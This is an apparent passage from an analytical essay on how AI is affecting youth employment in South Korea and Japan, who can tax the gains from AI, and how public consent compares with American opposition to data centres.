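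Hirschman thought parents would put up with waiting for their children's sake. In South Korea the number of jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 230,000 in the four years to June 2026, while the number held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000. Parents who have kept their jobs while their graduate children can't find work have lost their main reason to be patient.

### How fast entry-level jobs are disappearing

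Japan's loss of 200,000 mining jobs over nearly half a century isn't a fair comparison for South Korea's loss of 285,000 youth jobs in four years. Most of the miners lost jobs they held, whereas many of the young Koreans were never hired. The number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 has also been falling by around 200,000 a year. Since a little under half of them work, the fall in population alone would have removed some 350,000 jobs over the four years, more than the actual loss. The Bank of Korea accepts that population decline may have contributed a great deal.

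The industries that lost jobs are better evidence than the number of jobs lost. The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the lost jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Youth employment fell by 31.4 per cent in IT services and by 16.6 per cent in computer programming. The same industries added 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties, although the number of South Koreans of that age has changed little. These industries were therefore shifting towards older workers, not simply shrinking.

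Asiae's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) adds that youth employment fell more in industries where AI does the work itself than in those where it helps people do theirs. It is hard to see how a shrinking population or a general slowdown alone would cause that difference. The article is less reliable on graduate unemployment, which it says has risen to 7 per cent. According to The Korea Times, the rate was 8.2 per cent before 2022, so it fell. The rate for less educated young people fell faster, to 5.4 per cent.

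홍 (2026), in *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*, lists other causes that also fit the pattern. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected for it. Employers already preferred experienced staff. Working from home made it harder for juniors to learn from senior colleagues, who needed less help and so became relatively more productive. Oh Sam-il, who leads the Bank's employment research, concludes that AI is speeding up or amplifying a change that had already begun, which seems to be the strongest claim the evidence supports.

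The pace has been fairly steady so far. Asiae's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* reported an earlier count by the Bank, which used occupations instead of industries. Both counts work out at about 67,000 lost youth jobs a year in the parts of the economy most exposed to AI. But they mostly measure the effects of older AI systems, and companies expect further losses. South Korea's employers' federation surveyed 395 firms with at least 100 staff, 393 of which used AI. About 44 per cent of those expected to hire fewer young people because of it, as did about half of the large companies (신, 2026, *AI 활용 기업 44% “청년·신입 채용 줄일 것”…대기업은 절반*). Small firms more often expected to hire more.

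Japanese companies are moving in the same direction, but more cautiously. News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan’s Job Market* cites a Kyodo News survey in which 25 of 111 leading companies planned to take on fewer new graduates in fiscal 2027. 최 (2026), in *"AI 효율화"⋯日기업 22%, 3년 뒤 채용 축소 검토*, reports a later survey in which 22 per cent of firms said they might cut hiring within three years because of AI, starting with data entry, document work and other back-office jobs. The graduate market still favours students, though each holds fewer offers than before, according to News On Japan's *Japan’s Job Market Shifts With Economy*.

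Entry-level jobs may disappear slowly enough for firms to keep every promise they have made, because they made those promises to people who already had jobs. Nissan's 1983 guarantee protected its union members, but not the welders it might have hired in 1990. The black notebook went to miners whose records showed an employer, which a graduate whom no bank hired would not have. Oh's proposal does cover her. He would replace subsidies for each person hired with payments towards training and mentoring, and he questions whether tax breaks should favour investment in machines over investment in people. If South Korea's tax system does favour machines, the government is helping to set the pace at which they replace junior workers.

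### Who can tax the gains

From 1967 Japan's government paid for much of its coal programme with a duty on imported oil, so the fuel that displaced the miners also helped to support them. To copy this, a government would tax AI, which is easier if the companies that profit from it are in its tax jurisdiction.

South Korea and Taiwan can tax their chipmakers. The 125 trillion won that the South Korean government expects from Samsung and SK hynix in 2027 is a little under a fifth of the chip industry's estimated profits for 2026. Foreign investors have held about half the shares of both companies in recent years, and close to three-quarters of TSMC's, so much of the dividend money goes abroad. Tax from chips is also unreliable. Samsung lost money on its domestic accounts in 2023 and paid no corporate tax the next year. A worker whose allowance depended on this tax could lose both her job and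 her allowance in the same slump.

Models and platforms are harder to tax. The strongest models come from American companies, followed by Chinese ones, and the platforms through which most people use them are largely American too. Google books most of its South Korean sales in other countries. Its South Korean subsidiary paid about 15.5 billion won in corporate tax for 2023, while Naver, the country's own search company, paid roughly 500 billion. South Korea has had less room to change this since November 2025, when it promised the United States in a trade statement that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies.

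Only part of the gain from AI goes to the company that makes the model. Suppose a call centre in Daejeon saves 10 billion won a year by using an American system and pays 2 billion for it. The other 8 billion stays with a South Korean employer, which the government can tax and a union can bargain with. As long as AI companies compete on price, most of the gain should stay with the firms that use their systems. Hyundai's union is in an even better position, because Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas robot. The government and unions could no longer tax or bargain over the gains if a few foreign suppliers were able to raise prices after their customers had dismissed the workers who did the job.

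Singapore's industrialisation depended on multinationals from the start, and foreign ownership did not stop the government from taxing them, building flats and making people save. But those companies had factories in Singapore with local staff, while an AI company can sell to a bank there without employing anyone in the country.

### Votes, courts and strikes

South Koreans and Taiwanese have far more power to refuse government plans than they had during the decades of rapid growth. Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law in South Korea in 1980, and President Yoon Suk-yeol declared it again on 3 December 2024. Legislators got past the soldiers and voted Yoon's decree down within three hours, and four months later the Constitutional Court removed him from office. If South Koreans can overturn martial law and remove a president, they can presumably also stop an AI programme.

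South Korean workers under Park Chung-hee put up with terms that voters would now reject, so their compliance is a poor guide to what people will accept today. Japan's experience is a better guide because its miners and car workers could vote, sue and strike. Citizens of China and Singapore have gained far fewer such rights, and the older record may still apply to China.

Yet the people AI affects first are badly placed to use these powers. A graduate who can't find a job has no employer to strike against and usually nobody to sue. She can vote, but in South Korea's 2025 presidential election only about 15 per cent of eligible voters were under 30, and about a third were 60 or over.

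### Fewer workers

An ageing workforce makes it easier to promise that nobody will lose a job. In the earlier example of a plant with slow sales growth, 40 people left in a year and the company still had 24 too many. In an older workforce, 70 might leave, and then the plant would have to hire. Retirements can let a slow-growing company avoid layoffs, as rapid growth did for Toyota in the 1960s.

This should help most in Japan, which had about 87 million people of working age in 1995 and has fewer than 74 million now. Unemployment is around 2.5 per cent. According to 최, the worker shortage is leading Japanese firms to use AI to move staff into other jobs and raise productivity, and they have not planned across-the-board cuts. A care home that can't fill its night shift displaces no one when it buys a fall sensor, and the nurses may well be grateful.

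But the labor shortages and AI affect different jobs. In 2025 Japan's industry ministry projected that by 2040 the country would have about 2.1 million more clerical workers than it needed, and a shortage of about 3.3 million people able to put AI and robots to use. The clerks would have to retrain, and most will be well into middle age by then. Employers that shrink by not replacing retirees also hire fewer applicants, as happened in the 1990s. Japan now has fewer young people who would be affected, but their smaller numbers also make them easier to outvote.

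### Why few Japanese workers use AI

Only 8.4 per cent of Japanese workers use AI in their jobs, a lower share than in many rich countries, according to the Thai business daily Krungthep Turakij (2026). The newspaper attributes this to old computer systems, a lack of digital skills and companies' fear of mistakes. It does not list worker protest as a reason.

The communications ministry's 2025 white paper reports a survey of individuals instead, in which 26.7 per cent of Japanese respondents had ever used a generative AI service, compared with 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China. The Japanese figure covers any use, so it is not comparable with the figure for use at work. Around two in five of the Japanese who had not used such a service said they didn't need it, and nearly as many said they didn't know how to use it. This looks more like indifference than opposition,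 and it fits Japan's low scores for both excitement and nervousness in international surveys.

This shows neither consent nor refusal, because nobody has offered most of these workers AI in a form that changes their job. The absence of protest therefore shows little about how they would react if AI did change their jobs. For now, they can ignore it without being punished, which many employees elsewhere do not believe they can do. But Prime Minister Takaichi has said that Japan must transform the whole of society with AI. If employers take up her programme, they will decide whether workers can go on ignoring it.

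If the government treats indifference as a marketing problem, as it easily could, more advertising and training might raise the 8.4 per cent, but they would not establish what people want in return. Japan has time to ask them while most have nothing at stake, whereas the Shin-Kori panel began when two reactors were already 29 per cent built.

### The American contrast

American officials also say that their country is in a race, but the public has been much less willing to go along. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. According to CNBC's count, voters sided against data centres on 3 November in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states.

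The contrast fits the earlier surveys in which many Americans accepted the premises of the argument for an AI race but rejected its conclusion. It also shows that adoption is a poor measure of consent. The United States has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, far above Japan's, yet Americans object to AI far more loudly than the Japanese do.

The American votes on data centres don't show that East Asians would vote the same way if they could. Most East Asians have never had such a ballot, and a poll in Seoul or Taipei that asks a different question can't substitute for one. The votes aren't a random sample either, because a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already care about the issue. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so a vote against a data centre was often an objection to the terms on which it would be built,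 and the people who cast it may use chatbots themselves.

Even so, those American county votes against data centres may slow growth in Taiwan. EconoTimes reports that Taiwan's statistics agency lists tighter regulation by local governments, prompted by opposition to data centres, among the risks to its growth forecast. The agency presumably means American local governments, since American cloud companies buy so much of what Taiwan makes.
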